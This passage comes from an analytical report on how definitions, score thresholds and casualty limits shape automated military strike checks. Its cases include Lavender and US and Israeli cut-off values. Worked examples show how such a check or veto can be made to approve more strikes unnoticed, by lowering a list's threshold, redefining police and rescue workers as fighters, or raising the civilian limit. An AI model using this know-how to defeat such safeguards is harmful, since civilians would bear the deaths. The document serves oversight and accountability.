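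In the practice that Becker and Shane described, intelligence could clear a man after his death. An automated check runs before the strike, so a later clearance would only correct the statistics. The civilian count also depends on the age range. If the software used the Afghan range of 15 to 70 and one of the three children was a boy of 15, the count would fall to four.

### What the label does to the records

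Engineers who build or test a check need records of who died in past strikes. If those records count combatants by the same rule as the check, the check's mistakes will look correct.

Suppose 100 strikes hit houses like this one, each with six unknown men inside. Of the 600 men, 200 are fighters and 400 are civilians, and investigators later find enough evidence to clear 60.

| | Forecast by the check | Official record | Truth |
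|---|---|---|---|
| Women and children killed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Civilian men killed | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| All civilians killed | 500 | 560 | 900 |

The forecast was 60 deaths below the official record, an error of about 11 per cent, but 400 below the actual number. An inspector who had only the official record would conclude that the check worked quite well.

The rule also inflates the certainty score. The check classified all 600 men as combatants, and the record does the same for 540 of them, or 90 per cent. Engineers who set the software's scores by that record would give an unknown man near a target a certainty of 0.90, enough to pass a threshold of 0.90, when the correct figure is 0.33. Testing the score against the same record would not reveal the error, because the rule produced the record's labels.

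A system trained on these records would keep scoring men near targets as combatants even after the rule was withdrawn. To fix the system, someone would have to correct the labels and retrain it.

All of this assumes that investigators clear few of the dead, which is realistic where they cannot reach the site or lack staff. A US official told The Intercept (*Total Whitewash*, 2026) that the civilian harm team at US Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. Turse reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Such an assistant could repeat old classifications if it learned from old assessments, though there is no public evidence that this one does.

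### A list of named fighters in Gaza

A force can also do the opposite and record someone as a dead fighter only if it can name them. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database that used this method. It listed 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the military had marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead.

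Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. If the named fighters were the only fighters killed, 17 per cent of the dead were fighters and 83 per cent were civilians. Israeli politicians and generals had publicly claimed as many as 20,000 dead militants, which would be 38 per cent. Whether some 11,000 of the dead are classified as fighters or civilians depends on which count is right.

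The list probably understates the number of fighters killed, because it leaves out fighters the military could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The health authorities' total is also uncertain, because it omits bodies still under the rubble. The 83 per cent estimate could therefore be too high or too low. The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

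An intelligence source who had accompanied troops told the reporters that soldiers reclassified people as terrorists after their deaths. If that happened often, the larger public totals contain the same kind of error as the invented record above.

The database tracked fighters and did not approve strikes, but it shows that one military can hold two very different counts of the combatants it killed. Strike-checking software trained or tested on the broader count would appear far more accurate than the same software tested on the names. Even the names depend on who counts as a Hamas operative, a definition that reportedly shifted during the war.

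### The presumption of civilian status

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if they are unsure. The United States has never ratified the protocol, and for years it also denied that customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they join, contained this presumption.

The Pentagon set out that position in its Law of War Manual, the legal guide for US forces, first issued in 2015. According to a post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, the Pentagon warned in the old text that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep fighters apart from civilians. It said irregular fighters might exploit the rule by passing as civilians, which would put real civilians in more danger. It also argued that a presumption might demand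 more certainty than war allows.

The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, announcing that the manual now described a "legal duty" to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The new text calls this presumption the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment.

Some military lawyers objected. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), an essay on a Duke University site, calls the change a well-intended mistake that could endanger both groups. Another post in the series from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point criticizes the manual for not specifying how much information overcomes the presumption.

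A commander can tolerate that gap, but software requires a numerical threshold. The drone's perception system rated the man near the convoy 0.55 likely to be an enemy soldier. Checks with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90 would both presume him a civilian, but the first would treat the presumption as overcome and allow the attack, while the second would refuse it. The presumption determines the result when the software has no information about a person, but otherwise the protection it gives depends on the threshold.

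The new wording also refers to people a force might make "the object of attack", which covers the choice of target. It gives no rule for counting an unidentified man standing beside the target. A force could apply the presumption when it picks its targets and still leave the six men in the house out of its collateral damage estimate. Engineers would have to build the presumption into both the targeting test and the collateral damage test for a check to follow it fully.

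The old objection that fighters can abuse a presumption of civilian status still has merit. If all six men in the house were fighters in civilian clothes, a check that presumed them civilians would refuse the strike and protect them and their commander. But the force could strike later if it got evidence that the men were fighters, or found a time or a weapon that put fewer people at risk, whereas it could not undo a strike approved by mistake.

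The presumption was still in the manual in late 2026. The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025, released in August 2026, refers readers to the manual's July 2023 edition for the difference between civilians and combatants.

### Attacking people because they belong to an armed group

A man who is unarmed when he dies may still be a combatant. Just Security's *Legal Flaws in the Trump Administration's Notice to Congress* explains that in an armed conflict a state may use lethal force against members of an organised enemy force simply because they are members. It may attack them at home, provided the expected harm to civilians is not disproportionate. Counting every unarmed man as a civilian would therefore overstate civilian deaths, which is one of ODNI's complaints about outside estimates.

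It is hard to show who belongs to an irregular armed group. The Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University points out that a state's own law defines who is in its armed forces, but irregular groups have no equivalent. Their members may wear no uniform, live among civilians and do jobs that no regular army has. In its 2016 summary, ODNI listed some of the evidence its analysts considered: whether a person did work for the group similar to a soldier's, gave or carried out orders within it, or had acted in ways that reliably showed they were integrated into it.

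Good-faith disagreement about who is a member of an armed group can change a check's result. Suppose four of the six men in the house fight for the group, and the other two drive and cook for it full time, as soldiers do in a regular army. Under a broad test of membership, like the one the United States accepts, all six might count as combatants. The civilian count would then be five, and the check would approve the strike. The ICRC would count only the four whose continuing job is to fight, so the civilian count would be seven and the check would refuse the strike. A force that had adopted the broad test in advance, and had evidence about each man, would not be circumventing the check.

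The argument from membership does not justify the military-age male rule, because age, sex and presence in a strike zone are not on ODNI's list. These facts may prompt analysts to look for signs of membership, but a check that treats them as proof allows an attack without establishing the membership that would make it lawful.

### Drug smugglers as "unlawful combatants"

Since September 2025 the United States has used the word "combatant" for people who would previously have faced arrest. On 2 September that year, US forces began attacking boats that they said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. PBS News' *Trump declares U.S. in 'non-international armed conflict' with drug cartels* (2025) reports that an administration memo, obtained by the Associated Press a month after the attacks began, declared drug cartels to be unlawful combatants. A non-international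 armed conflict is a war between a state and an armed group, or between such groups.

By 30 November 2026 the campaign had killed at least 246 people, according to an Associated Press count in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). That day's attack was the 73rd the military had disclosed. US Southern Command said that "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat was involved in trafficking and called the six dead "narco-terrorists", but did not name them or give their nationalities.

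The military may not have known the names of the people killed in the boat strikes. After a classified briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept that Pentagon officials had said they did not need to identify the individuals on a boat (*Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*, 2025). They needed only to show a connection to a listed terrorist organisation or an affiliate. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* adds that this connection could be "as much as three hops away".

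In network analysis, a hop is usually one link, such as a phone call between two people. If everyone has 20 contacts and none overlap, one person has 20 contacts at one hop, 400 at two and 8,000 at three. Real contacts overlap, so the true number would be smaller, and the officials may have used "hop" differently. But such a test could still include many people who have never met a member of the group.

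Jacobs also said officials could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they could not meet the burden of proof. Some lawmakers wondered whether the government needed more evidence to detain someone than to kill them. Officials who spoke to The Intercept suggested instead that the government had evidence but would not expose secret sources to prosecute minor figures. A failure to prosecute therefore does not show that the intelligence was weak, but it leaves outsiders unable to test it.

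The legal argument for the strikes depends on the law that allows a military to kill people because they belong to an enemy armed group, and Just Security argues that the cartels do not meet its conditions. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires an organised armed group with a command structure, and armed violence of some intensity that normally continues over time. The administration had offered no public evidence of either. In its notice to Congress, it treated the flow of drugs, and the deaths they cause, as an armed attack. Just Security found no support for this reading in international law. If no armed conflict exists, the people on the boats are not combatants, and the military may not kill them for belonging to a cartel.

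Even if a conflict existed, someone would still have to decide who is a member. In a separate list of questions about the strikes, Just Security asked what makes a person a member of one of the 24 newly listed groups, and whether someone who runs drugs for profit becomes a target because a cartel owns the cargo.

There is no public evidence that an automated check reviewed these attacks, so how one would have responded can only be inferred. Suppose intelligence shows that a boat is almost certainly carrying cocaine for a listed group, but there is no information about the people on board. As with the Afghan drug traffickers in 2009, widening the permitted class, here to "people on a vessel connected to a listed group", would make the check approve a strike it would otherwise refuse.

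The expected number of civilian deaths would also fall to zero, because everyone on board, including any passengers, would now count as a combatant. Even a limit of zero civilian deaths would not stop the strike. According to The Intercept, a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

The administration told Congress about the new category and applied it to a whole campaign, so it looks more like policy than an adjustment to get one strike approved. A check like the governor could not determine whether that policy is lawful.

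### How the Pentagon counted civilian deaths in 2025

The boat strikes also show how a definition carries over into the official record. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the Pentagon assessed that US operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes in Yemen. For the boat strikes, it reported no incident in which civilian casualties were more likely than not.

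The Intercept puts the number of people killed on the boats in 2025 at more than 120. Counting them as civilians would raise the year's total from 153 to more than 273.

Commands now ask whether it is "more likely than not" that a strike harmed civilians. They answer yes if there is reason to believe it did and no stronger reason to believe it did not. The department excludes civilians who have lost their protection by engaging in hostilities, but unlike the rule reported in 2012, its published method contains no presumption based on age or sex.

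On 28 April 2025 US aircraft hit a migrant detention centre in Saada, Yemen, and the Department of War counted 68 civilians killed. The dead were Ethiopian migrants. Under the rule Becker and Shane described, any men of fighting age among them would have counted as combatants until there was intelligence showing they were not.

The department does not explain how it reached zero for the boats, but refers readers to the Law of War Manual for the different classes of persons. It most likely accepted the administration's description of the people on board as combatants. If so, the standard of proof did not affect the count, because investigators could have applied "more likely than not" perfectly and still found no civilians.

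The standard can undercount civilian deaths, which matters if engineers use its results to test a check. If ten strikes each kill one person who had a 40 per cent chance of being a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths is four. The record shows zero, because none of the ten people was more likely than not to be a civilian. A check that had forecast four civilian deaths would appear too cautious, and someone might loosen it to match the record.

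Definitions do not explain every gap between official and outside counts. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counted at least 238 civilians killed in the 2025 campaign in Yemen, 85 more than the Pentagon did. That gap may narrow, because 15 Yemen cases were still open in February 2026. In the three completed cases, the units involved relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. They interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the areas were contested.

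Corrections can take years. After an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command acknowledged that it had killed two civilians, a woman and a child. After civil society organisations sent more information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods, carried out more interviews, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had killed a third civilian, a teenage male. The report does not say how the command had classified him before then.

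## Lowering the bar for machine-generated target lists

A force can widen the set of people it attacks by accepting weaker evidence that someone is a combatant, even if it keeps the same definition of "combatant". When software ranks a whole population by suspicion, the force only has to lower the score that puts a person on the target list. The best-documented case is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets.

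*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) revealed the system in +972 and Local Call on 3 April 2024. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report of the same day relies on the same witnesses.

### How Lavender scored people

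Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military trained the software on data about known members. It identified characteristics those people shared and searched for the same characteristics in everyone else.

The characteristics it used are secret. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

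Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI that the method was probably positive-unlabelled learning. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) name the same method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender. Engineers usually train a classifier on confirmed examples of both groups, here members and non-members. In positive-unlabelled learning, they have confirmed examples only of members. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and members who haven't been identified.

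This makes it hard to turn resemblance into a probability. Let $s(x)$ be the share of people with profile $x$ who are on the list of known members, and $c$ the share of all members whom intelligence already knows. If the known members are typical of the rest, then

$$P(\text{member} \mid x) = \frac{s(x)}{c}.$$

Suppose 6 in 100 people with a certain profile are known members. If intelligence agencies have identified a tenth of all members, 60 in 100 people with that profile are members. If they have identified a fifth, 30 in 100 are. The surveillance data are the same in both cases, so engineers have to get $c$, the share of members already identified, from another source.

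The known members in Gaza were probably not typical either. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, but most of the people Lavender marked were junior.

The war may also have distorted the scores. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of Abraham's sources said that people changed phones all the time. If Lavender used the characteristics in the book, fleeing would have been enough to make many civilians look more like militants. The public record does not show whether engineers corrected for this.

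### From a sample to a list of 37,000

In earlier wars, the Israeli military allowed only senior militants to be bombed in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever their rank. The number of potential targets rose from a few dozen to tens of thousands, far more than analysts could investigate one by one.

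About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged about 90 per cent of the selections correct. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

The sample of 400 people was large enough that the margin of sampling error on the 90 per cent result is about three percentage points either way. How the staff defined a right answer matters more than the sample size. Abraham describes the 90 per cent in one place as accuracy about a person's affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere writes that the remaining 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a clerk or a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff tested for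 affiliation, the share of non-fighters on the list could have been well above 10 per cent. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes the related point that Lavender got about one case in ten wrong even by the military's own lax criteria.

An error rate of ten per cent across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors, and a Lieber Institute post concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. This estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that the error rate in the sample still held when the list was at its longest. Lists usually grow by adding people with lower scores, so the true rate may have been higher by then. The length of the list is not implausible, since the Israeli intelligence database reported in 2025 named 47,653 active members of the two groups, but that does not show that the list contained the right names. No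 one has published how many of the 37,000 the military attacked.

Before bombing the home of a suspected junior militant, officers checked the target's identity only by confirming that the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval. A separate limit on civilian deaths still applied.

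This check could not catch what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. It also could not rule out a male relative whose communications resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname. Another source said Lavender marked some minors because it did not require targets to be over 17.

Some of the officers defended the procedure. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A colleague argued that war leaves no time to build a case against every junior militant, so an army must accept the software's margin of error. B.'s argument would hold if grieving soldiers made more than one mistake in ten, but no comparison has been published. The military was partly responsible for the lack of time because it had chosen to pursue every rank at once.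 The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions. If a few more minutes with the file would have shown that a son was carrying the phone, taking those minutes seems feasible when the target is a man asleep at home.

### The denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military rejected the account, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom troops may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has also played down the system by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet.

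The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and explained that staff rank the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or shared its technology, though it could not confirm which. The statement about directives is easier to accept, because an army's directives can require an independent examination that some of its units skip.

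A December 2024 New York Times investigation also found that some units treated a listing as confirmation that a man was a militant, though others required further confirmation. Country News reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select and vet targets. Abraham's six sources could therefore be describing their own units accurately, while the military describes others that did more. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that it had acted lawfully.

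The dispute was still going on in late 2026. In September, Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on accounts from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military called the film riddled with errors and denied that it had let AI select targets. Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, but the film does not independently confirm the 2024 investigation because it shares a reporter with it and draws on earlier reporting.

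Academic work has not verified the reported facts either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists loose target definitions and the 10 per cent error rate among the features of Lavender that expand a state's power to coerce, and Woodcock and Rehak cite journalists as their source on its data. These studies help explain what the reported facts would mean, but they cannot show that the facts are right. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

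### Lower scores and a looser definition

B. told Abraham that on days when no one had a high enough score to authorise a strike, his unit attacked at a lower threshold. Superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets.

Pressure for more targets reportedly came from Israel's leaders. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Lavender, which listed people, explains only part of this increase, because the total also includes buildings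 proposed by a companion system called The Gospel.

B. also said that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times the military defined an operative more broadly, and the software began marking police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on these officers and workers, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. Civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of rubble. The law of armed conflict gives them specific protection and normally treats police officers as civilians too.

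Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores to the list without changing anyone's score, but broadening the definition can change the scores themselves. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data labelled "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on such data will treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy and give a higher score to anyone with a similar pattern, such as an ambulance driver who talks to the same dispatchers. The source told Abraham that even someone who thought the ministry's employees deserved to die should expect the training data to produce more mistakes among the general population.

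The boundary was vague even for people with closer ties to Hamas. Another source asked whether someone who helps the organisation without a salary, or a former member, counts as an operative. Woodcock describes the score as a measure of membership in militant groups or closeness to them, which would be a much looser test than the legal one.

B. attributed the lower threshold to a shortage of targets and mentioned no new evidence that people with lower scores were more likely to be militants than the military had thought, so his account does not fit an honest recalibration. It is less clear who had the authority to lower the threshold. Human Rights Watch found reports that officers set it, but none that gave their rank. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 people, entirely on his own initiative, to a system that alerted officers when a target came home. He did it because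 the number of attacks had fallen, and later thought it was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made.

None of this was circumvention of an automated strike check, because Lavender only proposed targets.

### How a worse list can appear more accurate

The military has not published Lavender's scores or thresholds, so this example uses invented numbers to show how much a threshold can matter. A territory has 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. With a strict threshold, the system marks 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.5 per cent of the other men. With a loose one, it marks 85 per cent of the fighters and 4 per cent of the others. In the last column, the threshold is still loose, but the force has redefined 8,000 of the wrongly marked men, all police and civil defence workers, as fighters.

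| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Loose threshold, broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and counted as fighters | 18,000 | 25,500 | 33,500 |
| Marked and counted as others | 2,350 | 18,800 | 10,800 |
| All men marked | 20,350 | 44,300 | 44,300 |
| Measured accuracy of the list | 88% | 58% | 76% |

An error rate of 4 per cent still puts many men who are not fighters on the list, because the territory has almost 16 times as many other men as fighters. A developer could truthfully advertise the loose setting as 95 per cent accurate, because that figure also counts the 451,200 men it correctly leaves off the list. The relevant figure for an attacker is the share of marked men who are fighters, which is 58 per cent.

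Of the 23,950 men added by the lower threshold, 7,500 are fighters, or 31 per cent, a smaller share than on the longer list as a whole. A source who used Lavender told Abraham that officers could go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a person, because "statistically it's fine". But the average for a whole list is a poor guide to whether someone who has only just cleared the threshold is a fighter. If a force tested the strict list and then lowered the threshold, its officers could keep quoting 88 per cent while attacking men who were more likely than not to be civilians.

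The broader definition raises measured accuracy from 58 to 76 per cent, although both lists contain the same men. An auditor who compared only those two figures would conclude that the software had improved. To discover that it had not, the auditor would need to know that someone had changed the definition, and then score both lists by the same one.

Thorough human review could correct many of the errors a low threshold introduces. If analysts examined all 44,300 men, kept every fighter and rejected nine in ten of the others, the list would shrink to 25,500 fighters and 1,880 others, making it 93 per cent correct. It would then contain more fighters and fewer mistakes than the unreviewed strict list. So if analysts did examine every target independently, as the Israeli military maintains, a low threshold would have mattered much less. The disagreement about review is therefore at least as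 important as the one about the software.

Reviewing the loose list at half an hour per man would take 22,150 hours, compared with about 246 hours at 20 seconds each. But the 20-second check would not remove anyone, because everyone on the list is male.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which is not about the military, also treats the threshold, the spread of scores and the amount of review as jointly determining a system's performance. It assumes, for simplicity, that reviewers are always right, but real reviewers may defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studied this tendency by comparing how US Military Academy cadets and members of the general public performed a hypothetical target-identification task. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use the algorithm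 appropriately, though the experiment could not prove that the training was the cause. The hypothetical task also did not reproduce the pressure for targets that B. described.

### A check that accepts the list's label

A veto like the ethical governor could take each target's class and certainty from a list like this, but there is no public evidence that any such veto has used Lavender's output.

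Suppose engineers connect such a check to the list in the example. For every marked man, the check receives the label "fighter" and a certainty of 0.88, the accuracy measured on the strict list. The check's acceptance threshold is 0.75. One man has a score of 62. While the list's cut-off is 70, he has no label and the check does not approve an attack on him. If someone lowers the cut-off to 60, he gets the label with a certainty of 0.88 and passes the identification test. The check's threshold is still 0.75, so an inspector who looked only at the check's settings would find no change.

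Careful engineers would test the longer list and correct the certainty to 0.58. The check would then refuse every man on it, including those with scores of 99, because they all have the same certainty. Its users could reasonably object, and they could fix the problem properly by going back to the strict list. But they could also redefine the 8,000 police and civil defence workers as fighters. The measured certainty would rise to 0.76, just enough for the check to accept all 44,300 men.

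Giving the check each man's own score instead of the label would help. The check could then apply its own cut-off, and the man with a score of 62 would fail whatever cut-off the list's managers chose. This would not protect against a looser definition of "fighter" in the training data, which raises the scores of rescue workers and people who resemble them. The check would receive a high score and could not detect that the people who labelled the data had used a different definition.

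Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve thousands of targets within seconds, a human signature on each strike is very little evidence of who is dying. An automated approval would be no better evidence. If nobody corrected the old certainty of 0.88, the check would pass all 44,300 men on identification, including 18,800 who are not fighters, without logging an override.

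## Raising the number of civilian deaths a strike may risk

A strike on a correctly identified target can still fail a check if the collateral damage estimate exceeds the civilian casualty limit. A commander can change the limit with an order, whereas changing the estimate takes new or false information about who is nearby. Both the United States and Israel have raised their limits during a war.

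### How a limit works

US forces called their limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. An officer could approve a strike if staff expected it to kill no more civilians than this limit. If they expected more deaths, Defense Daily reports, the officer had to refer the decision to someone more senior, such as the commander of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

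An automated check could apply a limit in the same way and refer the strike upwards, or it could refuse the strike outright, as the ethical governor does. An operator can avoid either outcome by raising the limit.

An invented example shows how much the limit matters. A force has located 100 junior fighters, each at home in a different house. Staff expect a strike to kill no civilians in 10 of the houses, four in each of 30, eight in each of another 30, 16 in each of 20, and 30 in each of the last 10.

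| Limit per strike | Strikes within the limit | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 120 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 360 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 90 | 680 | 7.6 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 slightly more than doubles the number of strikes that pass but multiplies the expected deaths by almost six, because each added strike is expected to kill more civilians than any that passed before. The 50 added strikes would kill 560 civilians, or about 11 for each fighter. Under the lower limit, a senior commander would have had to consider each of these strikes.

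### The American cut-off value

The American limit came about because a lawyer stopped a strike, according to Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who spoke to Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house. A military lawyer forbade the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later held a conference to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and four people stood near the target, a commander could tell the lawyers to stand down. Gersten criticizes legal second-guessing, but by his account the limit was created as much to get strikes approved as to prevent them.

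The number of civilian deaths a strike could risk varied widely. It was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A retired officer told Military Times that it reached 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. The officer said it depended on the target's strategic value and on how sensitive local people were to a foreign military presence. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) attributed the regional differences to politics.

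When the United States began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014, the White House did not apply the "near certainty" standard that Obama had set for drone strikes elsewhere. The official reason, Dilanian (2014) reported in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria*, was that the standard covered only strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Even so, the cut-off value for most targets was zero for much of the campaign.

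In April 2016, six defence officials told Military Times that the rules had loosened and that the number of civilian casualties a strike could risk now depended on the target's value and location. Commanders had previously accepted civilian casualties in only a few cases, but strikes in several areas could now risk up to 10. Since the previous autumn, the Pentagon had let the commander of the war, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, approve risky strikes that once went to Central Command. The riskiest still needed White House approval. Defense Daily dates the loosening to the end of 2016. Both accounts could be right if zero remained the usual limit until then while exceptions became more common.

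Some of the higher limits applied only to a small area, which could be a single city block, and permission to strike there might last only a few hours. A limit that narrow is hard to distinguish from approval of a single attack, as is the limit in the hypothetical example that a commander raised for an hour.

Requests for a higher limit seem to have succeeded almost automatically. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If so, setting the limit at 15 beforehand would have saved time without changing any of those decisions, but it could have affected strikes that Gersten never raised with Austin. An officer who has to wake the regional commander may drop a weak case or look for a smaller bomb first, and a higher limit removes that incentive.

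It is unclear how much the loosening contributed to civilian deaths. A US Joint Staff review concluded that delegating authority over strikes was not a major factor in the rise in casualties, according to The Soufan Center, a security research organisation. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. The coalition was fighting for the cities of Mosul and Raqqa in 2017, so deaths would probably have risen under any limit.

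The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said the department had not found such values effective or useful. No published number has replaced them, though American staff still estimate civilian deaths. The Joint Targeting School trains analysts in a five-level method that ends with casualty analysis (*Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus*, 2026). Even when the cut-off value was in use, the estimate was only part of the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) required commanders to apply the method when they judged proportionality, and to take account of their mission's rules of engagement. Those rules are often secret, so individual operations may still have unpublished numerical limits.

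Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who advised the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that the number had been replaced by a broader effort to reduce civilian harm, which covered training, planning, investigation and amends. The Pentagon adopted a plan for the effort in August 2022 and issued a department-wide instruction in December 2023. But the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025.

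Defense One reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised him for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that helped commanders limit harm to civilians. The Department of War maintains that US forces routinely follow policies that protect civilians more than the law requires. Engineers building an automated check for those forces would find no published limit on civilian deaths to put in it, so they would have to get one from a commander or choose it themselves.

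### Israel's orders of October 2023

Israel kept numerical limits and raised them. The main evidence is the New York Times investigation of December 2024, which drew on dozens of military records as well as more than 100 interviews. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports that the newspaper verified the orders with officers who knew their contents. Israeli military protocols set four levels of risk:

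| Level | Civilian deaths a strike may risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | none |
| One | up to 5 |
| Two | up to 10 |
| Three | up to 20 |

In earlier wars against Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely 10 or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack began, the military leadership made Level Three the standard, which let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. They could also attack small ammunition stores, lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas funds. They needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site, such as a school.

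Gersten said the American limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30 civilian deaths, but he put the typical limit for a low-level commander at zero. The Israeli order allowed 20 deaths for a target of even lower rank.

A second order, at 10.50 p.m. on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. The military removed this limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, also approved a few strikes on Hamas commanders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. Three officers said one of the targets was Ibrahim Biari, who died in an attack in late October. Airwars estimated that the attack killed at least 125 other people.

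A senior officer told the newspaper that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. Hamas fighters were still inside the country, and Israel's leaders feared an invasion by the group's allies in Lebanon. In its written reply, the military called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to the scale of the attack, the militants' efforts to hide among civilians, and Hamas's tunnel network.

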